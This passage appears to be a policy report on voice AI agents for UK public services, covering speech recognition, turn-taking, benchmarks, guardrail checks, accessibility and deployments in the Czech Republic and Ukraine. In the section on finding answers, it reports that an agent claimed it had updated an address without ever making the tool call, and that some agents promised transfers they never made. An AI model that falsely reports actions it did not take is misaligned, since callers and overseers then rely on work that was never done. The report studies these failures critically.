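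A keypad menu does much less than a voice agent. The caller presses 2 for benefits or 4 for payments, and each key leads to a prewritten branch. The platform that DWP set out to buy mainly replaces these key presses. A menu can send the caller to the wrong queue, but a voice agent also answers questions, so it can get the rules wrong too.

*ElevenAgents*, part of ElevenLabs' current documentation, lists four components of a voice agent: speech recognition, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), speech synthesis, and a turn-taking model that controls when the agent talks. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade because each stage passes its output to the next, including any mistakes, which later stages often cannot detect.

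### Working out when the caller has finished

The agent receives the caller's voice and any background noise as a stream of digital audio. Traditional phone lines carry only the lower frequencies of speech, which makes "s" and "f" hard to tell apart. A poor mobile connection loses fragments of the audio.

The agent has to decide when the caller has finished speaking. The crudest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence, but a caller looking for a reference number may pause mid-sentence for several seconds. Limebear explains in *Interaction models*, an article for ElevenLabs, that the company's turn-taking model also uses the caller's words. A sentence that ends "or is it still processing?" sounds finished, so the agent can reply without a long pause.

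Some systems start preparing a reply before it is certain that the caller has finished speaking. Telnyx, which sells phone and voice AI services, estimates that this typically saves 150 to 250 milliseconds but requires 50 to 70% more requests to the language model, because the system must discard the reply if the caller keeps talking.

ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* describes three settings for how quickly an agent takes its turn: eager, normal and patient. It recommends eager for customer service and patient for collecting phone numbers or addresses. A benefits call involves both, so the council would probably want to switch settings during the call, which the platform allows.

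The caller may also speak while the agent is talking. The agent should stop if she says "no, that's my old address" but carry on if she coughs or murmurs "mm-hmm". LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* says most voice agents rely on simple voice detection, which any of these sounds can trigger.

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three leading voice models in *τ-Voice* and found that each handled this badly, though in different ways. OpenAI's model correctly ignored coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people only 6% of the time. xAI's model interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns. Google's interrupted less often but failed to respond to nearly a third of what callers said. All three companies have since released newer models.

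### Turning speech into text

The usual measure of accuracy in speech recognition is word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with what the person actually said:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. Suppose the tenant calls on the 20th and tells the agent, "My payment was due on the thirteenth and hasn't arrived." If the software writes "thirtieth" for "thirteenth", it has made one substitution in ten words, so the word error rate is 1/10, or 10%. The agent may then tell her that the payment isn't due for another ten days.

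If the software had instead dropped "my" and "and", the word error rate would have been 2/10, or 20%, and the meaning would have stayed the same. The measure counts every word equally, so a lower score does not guarantee fewer wrong answers.

ElevenLabs reported that its live transcription model was 93.5% accurate on FLEURS, a multilingual speech test, according to AdTech Today's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime* (2025). ElevenLabs says the result covers 30 languages and that no other fast model had a lower word error rate. This accuracy implies about one error in every 15 words, so if errors fell at random, roughly half of all ten-word sentences would contain at least one. Accuracy in English should be higher than the 30-language average, but FLEURS uses sentences read aloud, which are easier to transcribe than the speech of a worried caller on a bad line. Error rates also vary with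 accent, disability and language.

Names and reference numbers are particularly hard for a voice agent to recognise because the rest of the sentence gives few clues to what they are. Ray and colleagues found that confirming the caller's identity was the main obstacle in the failed calls they studied. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and then could not help those callers any further. Keypads are still useful because accents and background noise don't affect a number that the caller types.

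### Finding the answer

The language model receives the transcript, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. For a general question, such as how often the council pays Housing Benefit, the software also searches a set of approved documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the answer more likely to follow the council's own rules. It doesn't help if the document is out of date or the search finds the wrong page.

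Answering the tenant's question also requires her payment record. To get it, the language model writes a request, known as a tool call, to another program. The program returns the data, and the model puts it into a sentence. Tool calls can also change records, for example by adding a new bank account, so a mistake at this stage can do more harm than a bad explanation.

A voice agent could open the wrong person's account. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested agents on calls to a fictional energy company and guarded against this in the software around the language model. The account tools refused every request until the caller's account number, name and one further detail matched the records. The tools then used the verified account, even if the model supplied a different number. Agents kept to the restriction in 99% of calls.

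In the same test, the identity check accepted names that sounded similar, and about three in ten successful calls depended on this. A stricter check would have rejected genuine callers whose names the software had misspelled, but a looser one makes it easier for someone else to pass.

Language models can also make things up, including actions they never took. In one call that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. The agent might similarly tell the tenant that it had marked her case as urgent when it had done nothing, and she would have no reason to ring back until the rent was overdue.

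An agent can also mislead a caller with accurate data. All 14 systems failed three of the energy company tasks because they reported that the bill showed nothing owing and didn't check a separate payment plan, which was overdue. A council's agent could make the same kind of mistake if it saw that a payment had gone out but missed a note saying the money went to the landlord.

### Speaking the reply, and how long it takes

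Speech synthesis is probably the most reliable stage. Ray and colleagues' reviewers found the agent's speech intelligible in all 91 failed calls they examined. But the agent sounds just as clear and confident when its answer is wrong.

ElevenLabs' agents start speaking as soon as the language model has produced enough words and a comma, so the caller may hear the start of a sentence before the model has written the end. This shortens the wait for a reply. In conversation, people usually reply within a fraction of a second, and after a long gap a caller may think the line has dropped and start talking again.

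ElevenLabs' component speeds and an outside measurement give a rough estimate of the time between the caller finishing speaking and the agent starting to reply.

| Part of the turn | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | about 150 |
| Generating the voice | about 75 |
| Detecting the end of the turn, running the language model, looking up records and sending data | about 1,955 |
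| Total | 2,180 |
| Optional check before the agent speaks | 200–500 |
| Total with the check | 2,380–2,680 |

Limebear gives the speeds for transcription and synthesis. The total is the median that Meyer and colleagues measured for ElevenLabs in September 2026, and the third row is that total minus the transcription and synthesis times. That figure is only approximate, because the test used an older ElevenLabs voice model, and ElevenLabs' *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* says the 75 milliseconds excludes delays outside the model.

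Limebear says the whole cycle can take less than a second, depending on the configuration. That may be realistic for simple questions, but the energy company's agent often had to consult account records. Even generating the voice instantly would have shortened the median wait by only about 3%. A council that wanted faster replies would gain more from a quicker language model or from speeding up its own databases.

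Ray and colleagues' figures of 0.90 to 1.15 seconds look much better, but they average the time an agent takes to reply with the time it takes to stop when interrupted.

Developers can also cover a long wait with a filler phrase, which ElevenLabs recommends triggering after three seconds. The feature is off by default, and its standard phrase, "Hhmmmm...yeah," may not suit a benefits line.

### Passing the call to a member of staff

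If the payment record makes no sense, or the tenant says she can't afford food, the agent should transfer the live call to a person who can help. It should also pass on the reason for the transfer, so that person already knows the problem when they start talking to her.

ElevenLabs' *Transfer to number* describes two main ways for a voice agent to transfer a call to a member of staff. In a conference transfer, the agent phones the member of staff, connects them to the caller and then leaves the call. With some phone systems, it can read the member of staff a summary before connecting the caller. In a blind transfer, the agent sends the call directly to the member of staff.

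Hugo Rayne of ElevenLabs told a government conference in June 2026 that agents could gather the relevant context before passing on complex cases, according to Government Transformation's *Transforming how governments serve citizens through voice AI*. That would spare the tenant from repeating herself, but only if the agent's summary is right. If the summary still gives the thirtieth as her payment date, the member of staff will start with the wrong date.

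A transfer fails most obviously when nobody picks up. Under the procedure in *Call transfer*, documentation from telli, another supplier of voice agents, the AI then returns to the caller and explains what happened. After a blind transfer, the agent has normally left the call by then, so the caller may reach voicemail or hear the phone keep ringing.

An agent may also promise a transfer without making one, or transfer a caller unnecessarily. In the energy company test, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones, although none of the tasks required a transfer.

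### Models that work directly from speech

Some newer models take in audio and produce audio without a transcript in between. In principle, they can use hesitation or distress in the caller's voice, much of which a plain transcript loses. *From Text to Voice* (2026) notes that this design avoids the transcription bottleneck of a cascade, but that researchers know less about how reliably it makes tool calls in realistic audio.

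A public body will find mistakes harder to trace with a direct model. In a cascade, the transcript contains the words that the language model received. If the tenant complains, the council can compare it with the recording and see that the software wrote "thirtieth". OpenAI warns that a separate system produces the transcript for its direct models, so it may differ from the model's interpretation and is only "a rough guide". A reviewer might read "thirteenth" when the model had understood "thirtieth", and never learn why the agent gave the wrong answer.

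ElevenLabs sells both designs. In its published description of Gov Voice, DSIT specifies only "generative AI voice technology", which could cover either. For decisions about people's money, the cascade seems better unless the direct model is clearly more accurate.

### How well agents complete whole calls

Tests of a single component can't show whether the caller got what she needed. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) went further and paired more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests with the correct tool calls or safety tests. But *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a correctly written tool call may still lack authorisation, fail to run or produce the wrong result.

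The better tests therefore check the records at the end. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that in τ²-bench, a 2025 test of text agents, success fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user through a task instead of acting alone. That is discouraging for public services, where callers often have to fill in the form themselves.

Ray and colleagues, most of whom work for Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, turned τ²-bench into a set of spoken calls. They gave the three voice models 278 tasks for imaginary shops, airlines and telecoms companies. The models completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no noise. With varied accents, background noise and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38%. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85%.

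*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on credit card support calls, generally with one request each, and graded both what the agents said and what they did. The same researchers later built a harder test using calls to an energy company. Each of its 100 tasks had two to four requests, and callers might be angry or have a television on. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 14 systems and excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls because of faults in the test.

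| Test | Tasks | Conditions | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, March 2026 | 278 in retail, air travel and telecoms | Clear audio | 31–51% |
| Ray and colleagues, March 2026 | The same 278 | Noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% |
| Meyer and colleagues, July 2026 | Credit card support | Clear audio | 43–71% |
| Meyer and colleagues, September 2026 | 100 on energy bills and payments | Quiet, street, café or television | 17–45% |

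ElevenLabs came fifth in the September test with 36.4%. xAI's Grok Voice came first with 44.7%, though the margins of error overlap. The top four systems all worked directly from speech, but this is weak evidence about which design is better. ElevenLabs' agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and customers can choose a stronger one.

Pipecat is a more useful comparison. It used the same language model and ElevenLabs voice but different speech recognition and turn-taking, and it completed only 17.3%. ElevenLabs' advantage must therefore have come from the other parts or from how the researchers set them up.

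These results don't mean that Gov Voice will fail two calls out of three, because Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests and suppliers had no chance to tune their systems. While the researchers were developing the test, a reference agent completed 94 of 112 single requests (84%). The success rate for many routine enquiries should be closer to that. The researchers work for Veris AI, which makes simulation software for testing agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such tests are necessary.

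The result for television is still worrying, since many people call the council from their living room. Across all systems, the completion rate fell from 38.7% in quiet conditions to 8.6% with a television in the background, because agents treated the broadcast as the caller or stopped talking when they heard it.

The simulated callers, themselves AI voice agents, were also poor judges of whether they had received help. They considered 2,072 calls successful, but 54.2% of these had failed. A caller told that a payment had gone through couldn't check, and a real caller can't either until the next bill arrives. A high resolution rate, which call centres often call containment, can therefore include people who hung up satisfied with a wrong answer. It also counts every transfer as a failure, even when transferring the caller was right.

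### What a public body can check

The easiest way for a council to control an ElevenLabs agent is to load its own guidance into the agent and instruct it to answer only from that. Someone has to be responsible for those documents and update them whenever the rules change. The council can also limit which tools the agent has. For example, an agent with read-only access to payment records can't redirect a payment, though it can still give a caller wrong information about one.

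Before launch, the council can run the three kinds of automated test described in ElevenLabs' *Agent Testing*: checks on a single reply, checks that the agent makes the right tool call, and whole conversations with a simulated caller. Staff can turn a real call that went badly into a new test. Because an agent may answer differently each time, they can repeat a test up to 20 times to get a pass rate.

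Repeating a test helps, but an agent that gets a question wrong 5% of the time still has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 36% chance of passing 20. ElevenLabs marks a pass rate of 80% or more in amber and anything lower in red, but 80% would be far too low for questions about whether somebody can pay the rent. The council should also make real phone calls to the agent with a television on, because the instructions for simulated conversations don't cover background noise.

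During a call, a second, smaller language model can check each reply against rules such as "do not give financial advice". ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* describes this feature as an early version that may change. The company's ready-made checks were off by default, but ElevenLabs recommended turning them on and planned to do so itself for new agents.

The council would have to choose between two modes. In streaming mode, the agent starts talking while the check runs, so the caller may hear up to about half a second of a forbidden reply before the call ends. Blocking mode holds the reply back until it passes the check. If the reply fails, the agent can try again or transfer the caller to a person, which is better than hanging up on somebody whose benefit is late. But ElevenLabs recommends streaming for voice calls and warns that blocking can be less predictable, so a public body that chooses blocking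 will have to test it thoroughly.

The council should set rules for transferring calls to staff rather than rely only on the agent's judgement. It could require a transfer after two failed identity checks, whenever a caller asks for a person, and at any mention of self-harm or having no money for food. It also needs a rule for evenings, when no staff are there to answer. ElevenLabs' tests can check that the agent uses the right number in each case, but the council would need to make a live call to check that somebody answers.

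After launch, software can review every call. ElevenLabs' *Safety framework for AI voice agents* describes a system that scores each conversation against set criteria and gives reasons when it flags a problem. Another language model does the scoring, so the scores can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues used a similar method and removed 60 calls from their results after finding that the automated verdicts were wrong.

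Staff should therefore listen to a random sample of calls, including those the software scored as successful, and compare what the agent said with the records. They could also count how many callers ring again about the same problem within a week or two. The tenant may have thanked the agent, but she will call back if the money still hasn't arrived.

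## Access for disabled people, people with low literacy and speakers of other languages

A voice agent that completes most of its calls can still repeatedly fail the same people. If a council's agent understands nine callers in ten, those it doesn't understand are more likely than the rest to have slurred speech, an unfamiliar accent or little English. Some of them belong to the groups that the memorandum is meant to help.

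### Service Standard point 5 and the law behind it

The Service Standard has 14 points that government teams follow when they build a public service. Point 5, on making sure everyone can use the service, covers phone lines and letters as well as websites. Teams have to do research with disabled people and support anyone who lacks internet access or the skills to use it. The government's guidance, *Making your service more inclusive*, lists 11 areas to consider, including whether people know the service exists and whether they can read information in English.

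The standard is policy, but several laws support it. The Department for Education's *5. Make sure everyone can use the service* warns staff that an inaccessible service may break the Equality Act 2010. The Act requires anyone who serves the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as changing a practice that puts them at a substantial disadvantage, dealing with a physical barrier or providing an extra aid. Organisations must plan for this in advance and can't charge the disabled person for it. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on factors such as cost and practicality. On an automated phone line, an adjustment could be a longer pause before the agent replies or a direct route to a member of staff. The Act covers Great Britain, while Northern Ireland still uses the Disability Discrimination Act 1995.

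The 2018 accessibility regulations apply only to public bodies' websites and mobile apps, so they would cover a voice agent on a council's web page but not the same agent answering the phone. Essex County Council's *Why accessibility is important* says the council's digital teams must meet international web accessibility guidelines, support common assistive technologies, include disabled people in research and publish an accessibility statement.

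Welsh councils also have to follow standards made under the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011. One of these requires any automated telephone system to provide its complete service in Welsh, so a council subject to it could not launch an English-only voice agent and add Welsh when the technology improved. Many UK government departments instead follow schemes under the Welsh Language Act 1993. Each scheme sets out what the department will do in Welsh.

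### People with sight loss and users of assistive technology

More than 2 million people in the UK live with sight loss, according to the NHS, and about 340,000 of them are registered as blind or partially sighted. Many already use a screen reader, software that reads out what is on a screen and lets the user jump between headings, links and form fields. Experienced users often set the speech very fast, and some prefer an older, more robotic voice because it stays clear at speed.

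A more natural voice adds little for people who use screen readers. They are more likely to get stuck because a developer forgot to label a button or uploaded a letter as a scanned image, and better speech synthesis does not fix those problems. It can even get in the way, since a page that starts its own audio will play over the screen reader.

In ElevenLabs' announcement of the memorandum, Narayan said that voice AI could help someone with a visual impairment "listen to information". Screen readers have done that for decades, so the case for voice AI is stronger for people who lose their sight late in life and never learn to use one. They could ask when their next payment is due instead of listening to a whole page. Staff can already tell them this by phone, so the improvement would mostly be shorter queues and longer opening hours.

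Assistive technology also includes screen magnifiers, switches, eye-tracking systems and communication aids that speak typed words. There is no good official count of its users. The government's Family Resources Survey for 2023–24 put the number of disabled people in the UK at 16.8 million, but many of them need no special technology to use a website.

A spoken conversation could replace a long online form for someone who can't easily use their hands. It may be harder than a form for someone who uses a communication aid, because typing each answer can take a minute and the agent may treat the silence as the end of a turn or of the call. ElevenLabs' "patient" setting might help, but a public body would need to test it with people who use these aids.

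### People with low literacy or little confidence online

About 18% of adults aged 16 to 65 in England had low literacy in the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, the source of the government's figures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that about 5% of UK adults have no internet access at home. The two groups overlap only partly, since many poor readers are comfortable with a smartphone and many people who avoid the internet read well.

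Narayan also said that voice AI could help people with low literacy understand information more easily. The language model's ability to rephrase text would help more than the speech synthesis, because a sentence such as "We have superseded your award from the date of the relevant change" is still hard to understand when read aloud. However, a simplified version could leave out a condition, such as a savings limit, and the caller would have no easy way to check.

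Spoken answers are also hard to keep. A caller who struggles to take notes needs a way to hear the answer again, perhaps through a recorded message. The official decision will probably still arrive as a letter.

People who lack confidence online often phone a public body to avoid using its website, but with a voice agent they would reach an automated system anyway. This may still be an improvement if the alternative is 40 minutes on hold, and they don't have to learn to use a new device. A fair assessment would compare the voice agent with the phone service they have now, including how long they wait and whether they get an answer.

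### Welsh speakers

The 2021 census counted about 538,000 people in Wales who could speak Welsh, or 17.8% of those aged three and over. Nearly all the adults also speak English, so the barrier is often having to discuss something personal in their second language. The barrier is more serious for some people with dementia, who may lose their English first.

A good Welsh voice agent could help a public body that struggles to recruit enough Welsh-speaking staff. The evidence on Welsh speech recognition is discouraging, but old for this technology. *A Comparative Study of LLM-based ASR and Whisper* (2024) found that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 31.9% in Welsh. Further training in the language reduced this to 18.1%. A system that combined speech recognition with a large language model did better than either version.

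Speech recognisers can also produce text in a language they handle better than the one spoken. *BlasBench* (2026), a test of Irish speech recognition, includes a recording of someone saying good afternoon in Irish. Whisper transcribed it as Welsh for "thank you very much for watching the video". A voice agent given that transcript would respond to something the speaker had not said. A related difficulty is that Welsh speakers often use English terms such as "Universal Credit" in Welsh sentences.

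ElevenLabs says it supports Welsh, but that doesn't show how well its products work in the language. A public body would need Welsh speakers from north and south Wales to test the speech recognition and to check the generated speech for mispronounced place names and wrong mutations, the changes Welsh makes to the first letters of words. Bangor University has developed Welsh speech technology for years and would be an obvious place to ask for help.

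### Speakers of other languages

In the same census, about 5.1 million people in England and Wales had a main language other than English (or English or Welsh in Wales). About 1 million of them could not speak English well or at all. They are the most likely to need an interpreter or a relative to make a phone call for them.

An agent that speaks Punjabi or Romanian could answer simple questions at any hour without that wait. People would also not have to rely on their children to interpret when they discuss debt or illness. This may be the most useful thing voice agents could do for access, because few councils can employ staff who speak dozens of languages.

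Mistakes are also hardest to catch when the agent answers in a language other than English. It has to recognise the caller's language, find the right guidance in English and translate it. Many official English terms have precise legal meanings and no exact equivalent in other languages. If the agent turns "you may be entitled" into "you are entitled", the caller could sign a tenancy relying on that answer. She can't check it against the English guidance, and the council's staff may be unable to read the transcript.

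Councils could reduce this risk by having professional translators approve a fixed set of answers about deadlines, eligibility and appeals. The agent could recite those answers and offer an interpreter for anything else. This would make the conversation less flexible, but the lower risk justifies that for information such as an appeal deadline.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

The most relevant evidence comes from real calls to two Scottish organisations, an advice charity and a housing association. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on about five hours of calls from each. Whisper's word error rate was 33.6% on the charity's calls and 22.2% on the housing association's, compared with 3.6% for people from Britain and Ireland reading aloud in a studio.

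Accent explains only part of that difference. Callers interrupt themselves, the line may be poor, and some of the "errors" were harmless differences in style. Extra training on about 47 hours of the charity's calls reduced the error rate on its calls to 24.0%, and similar training reduced the housing association's rate to 17.3%. Training on either organisation's calls also improved results for the other. Recordings from a few early users of Gov Voice could therefore benefit later users, if the government had a lawful basis for using the recordings.

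Conversational speech seems to cause more errors than the phone line. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, ran recordings through a simulated landline and measured the average error rates of seven systems. In English, the landline raised the rate for read speech from 4.1% to 10.4%. The rate for conversational speech was 19.9% without the landline, which added only 0.6 points. Short bursts of noise inserted between pieces of conversation raised the rate to 87.6%. The systems also tended to complete cut-off sentences with plausible words that the speaker had never said.

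In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of accent. They recorded 90 people asking banking questions in a quiet setting for NatWest, then added noise and phone distortion. In 10 of the 11 set-ups they tested, the best- and worst-recognised accent groups were less than 3.5 percentage points apart. Scottish speakers often did as well as people from southern England. In the remaining set-up, the error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. That gap appeared when the researchers fed the model one-second pieces of audio to imitate live use, but not when it processed whole recordings. A council should therefore test the live system rather than rely on results from recordings.

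Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found a larger gap between southern British and Irish English, averaging 9 percentage points across 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025. They chose to compare the standard accent with the worst-recognised one, which partly explains the difference from NatWest's results. The gap shrank over most of the period but widened again in the last few releases. In six of their eight sets of recordings, the gap between standard and minority accents showed no statistically significant sign of closing, so newer models can't be relied on to close it.

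Age is a less reliable guide to how accurately systems recognise speech. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which measured recognition of individual speech sounds, found different age effects in different sets of recordings. Among Chinese speakers in *WildElder* (2025), accuracy was fairly stable between the ages of 70 and 85 and fell markedly after that. Changes in the voice probably matter more than age itself. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia, whose speech tends to be slower, quieter and hoarser, with more pauses.

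The largest differences in accuracy concern dysarthria, a group of conditions in which damage to the nervous system makes speech hard to control. Stroke, cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease can cause it. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) cites an estimate of 170 cases per 100,000 people, which would mean roughly 117,000 in the UK. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight speakers. The best services got 1 to 2% of words wrong when the dysarthria was mild, but every service got more than half wrong when it was severe.

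| Speech | People or recordings | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a Scottish advice charity (Torgbi and colleagues) | About 5 hours | 33.6%, or 24.0% after extra training |
| Calls to a Scottish housing association (Torgbi and colleagues) | About 5 hours | 22.2%, or 17.3% after extra training |
| Banking questions in varied accents (Haq and colleagues) | 90 people | Accent groups 1.5 to 9.4 points apart |
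| Irish and southern British English (Metzger and colleagues) | Read sentences, 16 systems | 9 points apart on average |
| Mild dysarthria (Alsayegh and Masood) | 2 people | About 1–2% for the best services |
| Severe dysarthria (Alsayegh and Masood) | 4 people | Over 51% for every service |

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which training speech recognition software on recordings of a single speaker substantially reduced errors. This approach suits a person's own phone or computer, but a council can't expect people to supply training recordings before asking about a missed bin collection.

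### How misheard words become failed calls

Haq and colleagues also checked whether a language model, working from each transcript, made exactly the right request to the bank's software. For the set-ups with both averages, the results roughly fit a simple rule:

share of correct requests ≈ 85% − word error rate

Suppose a council's agent has a word error rate of 11% for one group of callers and 20% for another, about the gap between southern British and Irish speech. By this rule, it would get 74% of the first group's requests right and 65% of the second's. If a call needs two correct requests and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing it is 0.74 × 0.74, or 55%, for the first group and 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, for the second.

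| | 11% word errors | 20% word errors |
|---|---|---|
| One request correct | 74% | 65% |
| Both requests correct | 55% | 42% |
| Failed calls per 1,000 | 452 | 577 |

A 9-point gap in recognition becomes a gap of almost 13 points in completed calls. If the recognition gap were only 2 points, which is closer to most of NatWest's results, the second group would still have about 30 more failed calls per 1,000 than the first.

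The rule comes from comparing systems and may not hold for every accent. Among Scottish speakers, the link between word errors and wrong requests was much weaker, mainly because the set-up that did so badly on their speech still recognised many of the important words. Callers can also repeat themselves, but their accent may cause the same error again, and they won't know to try if they don't notice the mistake. The NatWest systems sometimes transcribed "60" as "sixteen" or "six", so a customer asking about 60 days of spending could get an answer about six days, with no warning that it might be wrong.

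A council can look for these gaps by asking people from each group to make test calls. About 250 calls per group would usually be enough to detect the larger difference in the example. Detecting the smaller one would take more than 4,000, so the central Gov Voice team should do that testing.

### Deaf callers and a way to reach a person

Better speech recognition doesn't help callers who can't hear the reply. Many deaf people use Relay UK, a service in which an assistant reads out what the caller types and types what the other person says. This delays every turn, so a voice agent that allows too little time for a reply may interrupt or hang up. RNID, a charity for deaf people, has long campaigned against services that people can reach only by phone.

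The same language model could answer by text chat, which would help many deaf people at little extra cost. About 22,000 people in England and Wales gave British Sign Language as their main language in the 2021 census, and some of them find written English difficult. They would still need a video interpreter or a member of staff who signs.

Digital-inclusion campaigners make a similar argument about people who are not online. Age UK, for example, wants public services to keep offline alternatives. A phone line run by a voice agent is technically an offline alternative, but it doesn't meet that demand if callers have to get past the agent to speak to a person. If the software can't understand someone with severe dysarthria, they should not have to fail two identity checks before reaching a person. The simplest remedy is to let callers press a key at the start of the call to reach a person,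 since this requires neither clear speech nor good English.

That option helps only if somebody answers. If a council cuts its phone staff because the agent handles most calls, a disproportionate share of the people left in the queue will be those the agent can't serve. Their waits could get longer even as the average wait falls. A council that wants to meet point 5 should therefore publish the waiting time for a person separately from the agent's response time.

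The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI can cause harm quickly and on a huge scale, and that its developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use it. A deaf tenant who could not get through would normally bring an Equality Act claim against the council, not ElevenLabs. The council can't retrain the speech recogniser, so it would need a contract that obliges the supplier to measure errors by group and fix them.

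### Free voices for people who have lost their speech

ElevenLabs' free voice cloning, its best-established work for disabled people, is separate from the memorandum. Its Impact Program gives lifetime access to people with permanent voice loss. The company also gives speech and language therapists free access and works with British charities, including the Motor Neurone Disease Association and the Mouth Cancer Foundation. It had helped more than 11,000 people by October 2026 and hopes to reach 1 million, according to Disability News Service's *Disabled peer uses AI tech to recreate the voice she used to* (2026).

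ElevenLabs' *A voice lost, now educating visitors to Windsor Castle* describes one of them, Irene Perrin, a former headteacher whose speech was among the first things she lost to motor neurone disease. TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease* reports that US Representative Jennifer Wexton addressed a congressional committee with a voice ElevenLabs had made from over an hour of old recordings.

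On 13 October 2026 Baroness Campbell of Surbiton became the first member of either House to give a speech in the UK Parliament with an AI-generated voice. She has used a ventilator full-time since 2012. Before October, she read part of each speech herself and a personal assistant read the rest. She found this exhausting, and some colleagues could not follow her. She made the new voice from old recordings and media interviews, including her appearance on *Desert Island Discs*. ElevenLabs' software turned her written speech into audio, which an assistive device played in the chamber.

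The Lords procedure and privileges committee allowed this as a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act. In the speech, which was on the government's health bill, Baroness Campbell defended personal health budgets, which let disabled people control how NHS money for their care is spent. She told Disability News Service that the technology had left her feeling "extraordinarily empowered", partly because nobody else would have to speak for her.

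She also acknowledged its limits. She has to prepare each speech in advance, so she can't use the recordings to respond to another peer during a debate. The software also needs good recordings from before a person's speech deteriorated. A peer with decades of broadcast interviews has plenty, but somebody newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease may have to start recording straight away.

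## Results from governments that already use voice agents

ElevenLabs cites its work for the governments of the Czech Republic, Ukraine, Greece and the city of Midland, Texas, as evidence that its voice agents suit public services. The Indian state of Karnataka joined the list in October 2026. Agents are definitely answering public phone lines in three of these five places. Most of the impressive figures come from ElevenLabs itself.

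| Place | In use | Planned or unclear | Who reports figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Benefits and employment lines | Whether callers can ask about their own case | ElevenLabs and the Labour Office |
| Ukraine | Pilot on the employment service's line | Expansion to 80,000 calls a month; extent of voice use in the Diia app | ElevenLabs and the economy ministry |
| Greece | A "rollout", with no details | Public services, tourism, endangered dialects | ElevenLabs gives none |
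| Midland, Texas | Overflow and after-hours calls | Main phone lines | ElevenLabs and the city |
| Karnataka | Nothing at the time of signing | Demonstrations and pilots | No results yet |

### The Czech Republic

The Czech service is the largest. When ElevenLabs launched its government programme in February 2026, it said its agents took about 5,000 calls a day on the national benefits and employment lines and resolved about 85% of them without staff. It also said the share of calls answered had risen from about 60% to nearly 100%.

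When the voice agent handles 85% of calls, about 750 a day still go to staff, and these are probably the difficult ones. If each lasts ten minutes, they take 125 hours a day, or about 20 people each spending six hours on the phone.

The Labour Office published its own figures in *Virtuální asistentka Eva* (Kantorová and Koudele, 2026), a joint presentation with Microsoft. It described a virtual assistant, Eva, that took 4,342 calls a day and coped with a peak of about 12,000. The presentation did not mention ElevenLabs, but the service and the scale match, so Eva is very probably the agent ElevenLabs refers to. The presentation credited AI with 90% of calls, which could mean that Eva resolves 90% of them or only that it answers them.

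They also compared the call centre in January and February of 2025 with the same months of 2026. Calls appear to have fallen from 353,380 to 164,465. An unlabelled figure, probably the share of calls that went unanswered, fell from 39% to 7%, which fits ElevenLabs' claim about answer rates fairly well.

But if that reading is right, the call centre answered about 216,000 calls in the 2025 period and only 153,000 in 2026. Staff who handled 216,000 calls without Eva could have answered every call a year later, so much of the improvement may have come from a fall in the number of calls. Eva could have caused some of that fall, because people who get through don't need to redial. The 2026 figures may also stop before the end of February. In either case, the rise in the answer rate is weaker evidence for the voice agent than it first appears.

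In its June announcement of the UK memorandum, ElevenLabs made a larger claim, that the Czech agents handled over 5,000 calls a day that were "previously going unanswered". With an answer rate of 60%, only 2,000 of 5,000 calls would have gone unanswered. For 5,000 to go unanswered, the lines would have had to receive 12,500 calls a day, more than the peak that Kantorová and Koudele reported.

The Czech Supreme Audit Office's *Digitalisation at the Labour Office has increased client comfort* (2025) examined a different part of the Labour Office's digital work, an online system for benefit applications. Claimants found the system more convenient, but online applications contained five times as many errors as those made in person, and staff had to sort them out. A voice agent could also create work for staff if callers follow its advice and fill in the form wrongly.

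### Ukraine and Greece

Ukraine's State Employment Service uses an agent that answers in Ukrainian around the clock. According to ElevenLabs' *Transforming Ukraine's employment services with AI voice agents*, it handled 2,698 calls in its first 80 days, or about 34 a day. On its government web page, ElevenLabs omits this number and advertises that it handles "25%" of Ukraine's national employment line.

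Most of those calls came when no person was available, so even a mediocre agent would have been an improvement for most of the callers. The agent took about 25% of all calls, and calls outside working hours, which nobody used to answer, made up more than 20%. If both percentages use the same total, at least four-fifths of the agent's calls came outside working hours. It took fewer than seven calls a day during working hours. That figure includes calls during air raid alerts, when operators go to shelters and the agent takes over the whole line.

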